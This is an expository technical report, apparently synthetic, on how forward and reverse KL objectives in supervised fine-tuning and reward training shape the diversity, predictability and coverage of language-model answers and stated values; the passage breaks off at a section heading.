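# Mode-seeking training objectives and the predictability and diversity of model values

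## Answers as probabilities, and the two directions of KL divergence

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the reply a user sees is one sample from that distribution. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, changes the probabilities so that the model follows instructions, solves problems and refuses dangerous requests.

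Post-training often also narrows the distribution, so a question that got many different answers from the pretrained model may then get nearly the same answer every time. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize, partly explains this. Researchers call an objective mode-seeking if it tends to concentrate a model on one or a few high-probability regions (modes) of a target distribution. They call it mass-covering if it tends to make the model put some probability wherever the target has some.

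This narrowing could be good or bad for safety. Suppose a model gives the same careful answer to a prompt a thousand times in a row. It may always give that answer, or it may still have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful one. In the second case, a thousand test samples would almost certainly not include the harmful answer, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion such conversations.

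### From a distribution to a reply

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens already written. An exponential is never zero, so every answer has some probability, even an absurd one. The answers with very low probability make up the tail.

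Aboulalaâ (2026) emphasizes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the network outputs an entire distribution, and that choosing a token from it is a separate step. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the network gives it. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, so the same prompt always gives the same text. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, plain sampling reproduces the greedy text only about once in 2,900 tries.

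Temperature adjusts decoding between these behaviours. It divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding. If a question has two one-token answers with probabilities of 99% and 1%, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling, and the rare answer falls to about 0.01%. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, often 0.9 to 0.95, so in this example it removes the rare answer altogether.

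Truncation is useful because it keeps implausible tokens out of replies. Aboulalaâ estimates that these tokens typically hold a few percent of the probability at each step, and at 3% a 500-token reply is almost certain to include at least one. But a developer can also use the sampling settings to make an answer rarer or remove it without any training, which changes what a tester can see. Anyone who wants to study the model's own distribution therefore has to sample at temperature 1 with no truncation.

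### The stages of post-training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of those answers, token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. This stage teaches the model to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text.

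In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one from each pair, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. The model being trained is called the policy. A KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which is the model before reward training. A number called β multiplies the penalty, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

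Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective and uses the same kind of comparisons, but it needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate answers during training. Its loss falls when the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than it raises the rejected answer's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that runs unit tests on the model's code or compares its final number with the known solution. The program typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers use RLVR heavily to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and Lambert notes that several recipes for training these models drop the KL penalty. Developers usually run the training stages one after another. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used roughly a million examples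 for SFT, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

### Forward and reverse KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Write p for the target distribution and q for the model. The two directions are:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln[q(y)/p(y)]

Each sum runs over all answers y. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they weight answers differently. Forward KL averages over answers drawn from the target, so an answer that the target contains and the model lacks counts heavily. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so an answer the model never gives contributes nothing directly to the sum.

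Suppose the target gives one rare answer a probability of 1%, and the model drops that answer but keeps the others in the same proportions. The other probabilities each grow by a factor of 1/0.99, so reverse KL is ln(1/0.99), about 0.0101 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Forward KL has no upper limit, because it depends on the ratio p(y)/q(y), which grows without bound as the model's probability for the rare answer, q(y), approaches zero.

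| Model's probability for the rare answer | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as the target) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0100 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.0101 | no upper limit |

Cutting the answer's probability a hundredfold raises reverse KL to about 94% of the value it reaches when the answer is removed entirely. Forward KL keeps growing without limit, by roughly 0.046 nats for every further hundredfold cut.

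The asymmetry reverses for answers that the target rarely gives and the model gives much more often. If the target gives an answer 0.01% of the time and the model gives it 1% of the time, the figures swap, to 0.036 nats for reverse KL and 0.0095 for forward KL. Reverse KL therefore penalises the model more for producing answers the target makes unlikely. But the penalty is tiny when both probabilities are very low. Suppose the target gives a harmful answer with probability one in a billion and the model gives it with probability one in a million, a thousand times too high. The reverse KL is only about six millionths of a nat, so correcting the error would barely improve the objective.

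The two directions correspond to the training stages. Forward KL equals the average log loss on answers drawn from the target, minus the target's entropy, which does not depend on the model. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising forward KL toward the distribution behind the training data. Reward training with a KL penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL toward a distribution defined by the reward and the reference model. Lambert derives both results, as does *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025). Concluding from them that SFT preserves variety and reinforcement learning destroys it relies on a picture that may not apply to language models.

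### One bell curve, two peaks

The picture comes from the statistical problem of approximating a complicated distribution with a simple one. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, one tall and narrow and one short and wide. Minimising forward KL gives the bell curve the same mean and variance as the whole target, so it stretches across both peaks and can put much of its probability on the valley between them. Minimising divergences on the reverse-KL side fits the curve to one peak. The penalty for leaving out a region is about equal to the probability it holds, so the fit keeps regions with a lot of probability and drops those with little. Minka described this behaviour as mode-seeking.

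Another of Minka's examples is closer to question answering. Two yes-or-no variables always agree: both are "yes" with probability 3/4 and both "no" with probability 1/4. The approximation has to set each variable independently, so it cannot represent the agreement. Minimising forward KL gives each variable the correct 3/4 probability of "yes", but the two then contradict each other in 6 cases out of 16, which never happens under the target. Minimising reverse KL always sets both to "yes", which avoids contradictions but loses the minority answer. Neither outcome is obviously better from a safety perspective.

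*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, gives an exact version of the one-peak result. If the target consists of separate peaks and the model can reproduce only one of them, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that peak's weight. With weights of 60% and 40%, the reverse KL is 0.51 nats for the larger peak and 0.92 for the smaller, so minimizing it selects the larger peak.

All of this depends on the model being too simple for its target, or "under-powered", as *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) puts it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested both a simple model and a flexible one. A single bell curve showed the textbook behaviour, but when the model had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, both directions of KL recovered both peaks. This is because, in the 60–40 case, a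 model that can represent both peaks can reduce the 0.51 nats to zero by restoring the missing one, so the one-peak solution is no longer the best available.

A language model is much closer to the flexible case, since it can give 60% to one answer and 40% to another. But it cannot match every distribution over texts, and training stops before the optimum, so the textbook picture may still describe part of what happens during training. Suppose the model's probability for the rare answer from the table has fallen to 0.0001%. The pull on its logit back toward the target's 1% is about a thousand times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL, because the reverse-KL pull scales with the probability the model still gives the answer. A policy that learns from its own samples will hardly ever draw the answer, so it will rarely be able to reinforce it. A real training run could therefore take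 impractically long to recover the answer, even though the optimum includes it.

Making the policy more flexible can even reverse the textbook ranking. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy that already covers an "old" peak and must learn a "new" one. They stopped each run when the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost. A policy limited to a single bell curve followed the textbook ranking, losing 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A two-peak policy lost 0.12 under forward KL but kept the old peak largely intact under reverse KL. Their experiments on real models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the two-peak simulation: SFT damaged performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did. Those experiments measured lost skills, not lost variety within the answers to one prompt.

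In the simulation, the forward-KL runs drew their data only from the new peak, which explains much of their result. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when a mixture model can represent every peak, training it with forward KL on data from only some peaks drives the weight of the others to zero. A mass-covering objective covers only what is in its target distribution. If the fine-tuning data contain one style of answer to a moral question, a model that fits them perfectly will give only that style. For a flexible model, the direction of the divergence matters less than the shape of the target distribution.

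### Values, and four properties of a distribution

In this report, a model's values are the stances it expresses and acts on across repeated samples and different prompts. A single reply is weak evidence of a stance because it is only one sample, and a hundred replies to the same wording are also weak evidence. A model's default stance is the one it takes when the prompt asks for no particular perspective. Its steerability is its ability to adopt another perspective when told to, and a model with a rigid default can still be easy to steer.

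The values a model states do not always match how it acts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' self-reported values shifted moderately with the wording of the prompt, whereas their decisions in value-guided tasks were highly stable. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) tested whether the values a model states predict how it rates actions in a concrete conflict, such as an important meeting that clashes with a child's graduation. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) posed dilemmas with and without naming the value behind each option and counted how often the model's choice stayed the same. Agreement generally rose with alignment training, though one Llama 3 model was an exception. A questionnaire alone is therefore a poor way to measure a model's values, and the better studies look at its choices.

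Four properties of the answer distribution are easy to confuse. Predictability is how well one can guess the model's answer in advance. Diversity is how much the model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Coverage is how many of the acceptable answers keep a usable probability. Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives an answer matches how often that answer is right.

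The request "Name a prime number below 20" has eight correct answers. A model that always replies "7" is perfectly predictable and never wrong, but it covers only one of them. It is also calibrated, since it gives probability 1 to an answer that is always right. A model that picks evenly among the whole numbers from 1 to 19 is diverse and covers all eight primes, but it is wrong 58% of the time. A third model that picks evenly among the eight primes is diverse and never wrong, but it is not calibrated, because it gives each prime a probability of 12.5% even though each is always right. Strict calibration assumes a question with one right answer. Many questions about values have no single right answer, and the nearest substitute is to compare the model's distribution of answers with that of some population of people.

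In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) separately measure how well a model covers the valid answers, how well it matches a given distribution, and how well it can be steered by new information in the prompt. To measure coverage, they drew 100 answers at temperature 1 on each of 22 tasks where a program could verify correctness. They recorded the number of valid answers, the share of those that were distinct, and the number of distinct valid answers. They removed duplicates by exact text match, which suits short checkable answers but would overstate variety in essays, where two texts can make the same point in different words.

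Models can answer medical dilemmas very predictably without agreeing with people. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which two treatments are both reasonable and each sacrifices something, such as a patient's autonomy or protection from harm. They put every case to 12 models ten times at temperature 1, and once to each of 25 physicians. The physicians disagreed a great deal, with a median entropy per case of 0.855 bits, which is what an 18-to-7 split produces. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, meaning that the model gave ten identical answers in at least half the cases. The models' answers also did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −0.005).

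Ten samples is a small number, and an answer with a true probability of 10% would fail to appear in ten draws about a third of the time. Still, the pattern across 50 cases is hard to attribute to luck. The models differed from one another, and most had priorities within the physicians' range. So models as a group offer the variety that a panel of doctors would bring to a hard case, but a patient who asks one model repeatedly will mostly get the same view.

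## What reward training with a KL penalty aims at

Simple algebra gives the exact target distribution for reward training with a KL penalty. This target largely determines how much variety a flexible model can keep. Developers often use small values of β, the penalty's weight, and at these values the target can put nearly all its probability on one answer.

### The target distribution

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

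J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything into one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

This is almost a reverse KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the quantities π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

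G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖G)

Because Z does not depend on the policy, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to G, and the best policy is G itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and traces the objective back to control theory. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to agents, with y standing for a whole trajectory instead of a single reply.

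Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The target is then:

| β | A (reward 0.8) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 34.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 0.009% | 99.99% | about 3 × 10⁻³⁸% |

At β = 1, the target distribution stays close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, answer B becomes more likely than A, and at β = 0.01, B has almost all the probability, although A's reward is only slightly lower.

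No entry in the table is exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this always holds when the reference model gives every answer some probability, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. An answer can still become so unlikely that nobody will ever sample it, as C does in the bottom row.

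### What the ratio of two answers depends on

Dividing G(y₁) by G(y₂) cancels Z, which leaves a formula that needs only the two answers:

ln[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

It also works for two groups of answers, such as all the wordings of one opinion and all the wordings of another, as long as the answers within each group earn the same reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

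In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, GX-Chen and colleagues used the formula to ask whether the usual objective has a diverse solution. They first consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 2.6 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

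At that setting, even a much smaller gap of 0.005 gives a ratio of about 148 to 1, and probably no reward model trained on human comparisons is that accurate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. When two answers are about equally good, the trained model may favor one because of noise in the reward model. When people disagree about which is better, it may favor the one that a narrow majority prefers.

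The penalty is also weak in absolute terms. A policy that always gives one answer y has a KL divergence from the reference model of −ln π_ref(y). If the reference model gives that answer once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.014 units of reward. The policy can stop giving any other answer if this one's reward exceeds the alternatives' by slightly more than that. The penalty is larger for repeating a long text word for word, because any exact wording has a far smaller reference probability, but a policy can vary its wording and still always make the same point.

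If the answers differ in both reward and reference probability, there is one value of β at which the target makes them equally likely:

β = [R(y₂) − R(y₁)] / [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes and two high-reward peaks. The more familiar peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred peak switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and in the trained policy it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Lowering β further strengthens the preference for the higher-reward peak rather than bringing the two back into balance.

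### When correct answers earn equal rewards

In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The reward term then cancels when any two of them are compared, so the ratio of their probabilities in the target is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In another simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training.

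Dymetman works out this case in detail. If the reference model passes the check with probability A, the target passes it with probability

A · exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A · exp(1/β)]

A developer who wants a 90% pass rate needs β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.45 if it passes half the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding every answer that fails.

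When β is exactly zero, as in RLVR recipes that drop the KL penalty, the objective is the pass rate alone. A policy that always repeats one correct answer then scores the same as the filtered model. The objective neither favours nor opposes variety, so how much the trained policy's answers vary depends on how training proceeds.

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have high probability, so a 15-to-1 split does not qualify. But the word "collapse" can be misleading here, because the reference model had the same split and the objective has not removed any variety among correct answers. The objective creates concentration when rewards differ and β is small, but when rewards are equal it only preserves the concentration already in the reference model. In the equal-reward case, a policy that ends up narrower than its reference model does not match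 the target distribution.

### A forward-KL penalty has a different target

If reverse KL is mode-seeking, an obvious remedy is to penalise the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead. To find the new target, consider moving a tiny amount of probability to answer y. The objective rises at the rate R(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. Calling the common value Λ and solving for the policy gives

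G_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / [Λ − R(y)]

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, and its value makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers in the earlier example, the target becomes:

| β | A (reward 0.8) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 33.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 39.8% | 59.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 94.1% | 0.1% |

This target also concentrates on the best answer as β falls, but much more slowly. In the last row, C keeps a probability of about one in a thousand, because its probability shrinks in proportion to β rather than exponentially. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 they end up at about 200 to 1, compared with about 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse-KL penalty. A forward-KL penalty therefore keeps a much heavier tail, which includes bad answers as well as good ones.

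It doesn't help when rewards are equal. Two correct answers have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the reference model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a single ideal training step that stays close to the current policy. That step multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

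GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that optimising this objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL divergence, so it may not be mass-covering. When a policy π minimises forward KL toward a fixed target h, how strongly training favours each answer y depends on h(y)/π(y). The penalised objective contains a similar term, π_ref(y)/π(y), but adds the reward separately. Unless the reward is constant, no fixed h can reproduce this combination, because h would have to change whenever the policy did.

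Minimising forward KL toward G would require supervised fine-tuning on samples from G, which nobody can draw directly. Some methods approximate this by sampling answers, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them. The labels in published methods can also be misleading. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, may have estimated the forward penalty when its designers intended the reverse one.

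### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that follows from the condition for equal probabilities. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

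R(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Rewards below the threshold stay the same. A good answer that the reference model rarely gives receives a bonus that exactly cancels its lower reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely in the target. At β = 0.01, an answer ten times less likely than the anchor receives a bonus of only 0.023.

They first tested MARA on a simple task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Under ordinary training with a reverse-KL penalty, all but one of the reported runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one of the numbers. Switching to a forward-KL penalty did not solve this problem. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

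The second test used open-ended requests. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its answers. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model. The closest comparison for MARA is RLOO, the algorithm it modifies here.

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
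|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

These results are encouraging but modest. The standard error of each distinct-answer count is about 0.25, so the difference between RLOO and the reverse-KL version of MARA could easily be noise. The forward-KL version did better, by about 0.7 answers. Semantic diversity, the distance between the answers' meanings according to an embedding model, fell under every kind of training, including MARA. There was also little collapse to fix, since RLOO gave only about 0.1 fewer distinct answers than the untrained model. In a drug-design test, MARA generally found slightly more high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, with similar structural variety.

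A drawback of MARA is that the reference model's probability cancels out of the target for answers above the threshold. That probability normally protects against strange texts that the reward model overrates, but MARA's target gives such a text the same probability as a sensible answer. The method is therefore safest when the reward is hard to exploit, as when a program checks a numerical answer. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so a view that people can express in many ways would still get more probability than one with few wordings. It does not help a viewpoint that the reward model scores below the threshold.

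### What survives of the mode-seeking explanation

Reverse KL is not a general explanation for lost variety, as the target formula shows, though many papers explain the loss this way. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of reasoning models to methods that minimise reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the standard penalty as mode-seeking and propose other divergences as a remedy. But a flexible policy can recover every peak of its target under reverse KL, as the two-peak test showed, and if the target has only one well-supported answer, a policy that matches it perfectly will have only one too. The forward-KL penalty also concentrates the policy when β is small, so changing the direction of the penalty does not guarantee variety.

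The mode-seeking account still applies when the policy cannot represent its target, which Dymetman argues is the normal situation for language models. To match the filtered model, a policy would have to weight each next token by the chance that an answer continuing from it will eventually pass the check. For a hard problem, knowing that chance at every step may be as difficult as solving the problem. Memorising one correct answer is easier, because the policy only needs to learn one token at each position.

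Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last token after seeing only the middle one, so it cannot directly copy the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six valid sequences, which had almost none under the policy trained at β = 0.2.

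Training the same restricted policy to minimise forward KL toward the filtered model avoided the collapse, but the policy passed the check only about 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the original model. The textbook trade-off therefore returns when the policy is too simple, with reverse KL giving one reliable answer and forward KL covering a broad range of answers but producing mostly invalid ones.

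Collapse can also happen when the policy is able to represent the target. Dymetman removed the restriction from the small model and still saw collapse at low β. Early in training, the strong pressure to pass the check concentrated the policy on a few sequences before it could approach the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depends on the course of training as well as the target.

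The experiment with 1s and 2s supports the same conclusion. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs ended with only 1, which was more likely under the base model, but some ended with only 2. A target that preserves the original ratio can't explain the runs that ended with only the less likely answer. The paper's theory explains collapse under unequal rewards well, but something else seems to have caused the collapse in this experiment, the paper's simplest with a language model.

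*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes one possible cause of mode collapse. It studies gradient ascent on average reward when each outcome has its own logit. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 20%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and the second's at only 0.06, so the first becomes increasingly likely relative to the second.

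Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong for a real training run because the advantages shrink toward zero as the wrong answer disappears, and the drift slows. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward the reference model's, though only weakly when β is small. Huang and colleagues identify a second possible cause, random noise in each batch of samples, which under certain conditions lowers a policy's expected entropy even when every answer earns the same reward.

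### Bayesian updating, and whether variety is wanted

Korbak and colleagues start from the same formula but view the penalty much more favourably. They attribute collapse to maximising reward alone. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy under that objective produces only that text. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because the optimum itself is degenerate. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward training made outputs less fluent or more repetitive.

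Korbak and colleagues interpret reward training with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the strength of the evidence, and G is the updated distribution. The log-ratio formula is then Bayes' rule, since the new odds between two answers are the old odds multiplied by the relative strength of the evidence for each. They conclude that the penalty keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. They also recommend treating choosing a target and reaching it as separate problems, since either can fail even if the other succeeds.

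GX-Chen and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and the two papers' conclusions differ mainly because of β. A Bayesian update preserves variety only if the evidence is moderate. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 counts as evidence of 10⁴³ to 1, which would overwhelm almost any prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that under a weak penalty the reward acts almost like a certain observation, while a strong penalty produces only a modest update.

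*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a practical reason to be cautious about the formula, which is that developers often stop training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model, and an explicit penalty then changes little. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but did not improve the true quality of the answers. A policy that stops early may be far from its target, so the released model may still give several answers even if the target has only one.

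Other alignment researchers have questioned whether collapse is a failure. They argue that an agent should choose the action that looks best given its beliefs. A robot crossing a maze does better to take the shortest route than to pick at random among the five shortest. If a user wants ten different ideas, the developer can build that into the reward, for example by asking for a solution that works if all the earlier ones have failed. They see staying close to a distribution learned from web text as a rough substitute for specifying what one wants.

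Defenders of the penalty reply that developers cannot specify what they want that precisely. A reward model is only a proxy for human preferences, and strong optimisation can find texts that the reward model overrates. Human writing carries a lot of information about what people value and how they reason, so keeping the policy near it guards against errors in the reward. The case for the penalty is even stronger when people use the model as a source of knowledge, because they may need an accurate spread of possibilities.

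The objection holds where the reward is trustworthy and one answer is best. It is much weaker where several answers tie, or where their scores differ by less than the reward model's error, because the policy will then converge on one for no good reason. Many questions about values are like this, including the medical dilemmas on which the physicians disagreed.

Korbak and colleagues accept that people may care only about the best output for tasks such as translation, but they still see two uses for a full distribution. Developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty, and they can sample many answers and combine them, which often works better than taking the single most likely text. Decoding can also narrow a broad distribution much more easily than it can widen a narrow one. Doubling the temperature only takes the square root of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so odds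 of 10⁴³ to 1 would still be more than 10²¹ to 1.

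## Where variety is lost during training

The target distribution determines how much variety a perfectly trained model would keep. Real models go through several stages of training and match none of their targets exactly, so finding where variety is lost requires comparing a model before and after each stage. Researchers first suspected reinforcement learning, partly because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI had trained one model.

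### The first suspect

janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described the odd habits of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. (The name is the pseudonym of a researcher then at Conjecture, an AI safety company.) When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave more than 99% probability to the next token. For a random integer between 0 and 100 its favourite was 97. The original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

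Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. Sensible alternatives and nonsense had both become very unlikely, so a temperature high enough to produce the alternatives also produced nonsense. But the model could still generate fairly evenly distributed random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, so the collapse depended on the kind of prompt.

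janus blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply that repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF, and its preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have more entropy than the tuned ones.

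A commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. One of janus's examples shows why. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had told janus about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model's next-token entropy might be fairly high at every step even though its stories always end in the same scene.

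Another reply was that OpenAI wanted the model to lose entropy. If a model puts the chance that a claim is true at 80%, its users want it to answer "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. This is a good defence for questions of fact, but it doesn't cover requests for random numbers, where the answers should vary. The same reply said RLHF handles such requests badly because a reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't distinguish a model that always picks 97 from one that picks 97 once in a hundred tries.

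These models are long obsolete, and the evidence on both sides came from a handful of prompts. But the correction left a puzzle, because the training that produced the preference for the number 97 was apparently a form of supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is supposed to be mass-covering.

### Imitation copies the narrowness of its data

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Under the simplifying assumption that the model's choice of next step depends only on where it is and where it is going, they proved that the best solution for SFT gives each next step exactly the frequency it has in the training data. The loss is therefore mass-covering only over the steps that the data contain. If nine out of ten training routes from one point turn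 left, the model turns left 90% of the time. If no training route turns right there, the model never does, even when the right turn leads to the destination.

Chat training data usually contain far fewer answers per prompt than this. If a prompt occurs only once, with a single answer, the literal target gives that answer a probability of 1. A model that memorised the training set would always give the same answer to each such prompt.

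Learning from similar prompts together normally preserves variety in a model's answers. Suppose the data include a hundred differently worded requests for a random number from 1 to 10, and the annotators' answers are evenly spread. Unless the wording helps to predict the answer, the model does best by spreading its own answers evenly too. If most annotators wrote 7, it does best by mostly answering 7. But if training repeats the examples often enough for the model to memorise which number goes with which wording, it can become certain of one answer for each wording, even though the data as a whole were varied.

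Developers often narrow the data further. Keeping only highly rated answers, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, applies a preference before training begins. If raters like even-handed replies to controversial questions, the data will contain many of them, and the model may also give such replies to questions with a clear answer, such as whether bugs are real. Developers also commonly use distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a "teacher" model. The teacher is then the target distribution, as Huang and colleagues point out, so if it gives one answer 95% of the time, a perfect student will do the same. The teacher's own reward training may have concentrated its answers in this way, in which case the student's mass-covering loss passes on the results of a mode-seeking one.

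### How a small lead grows

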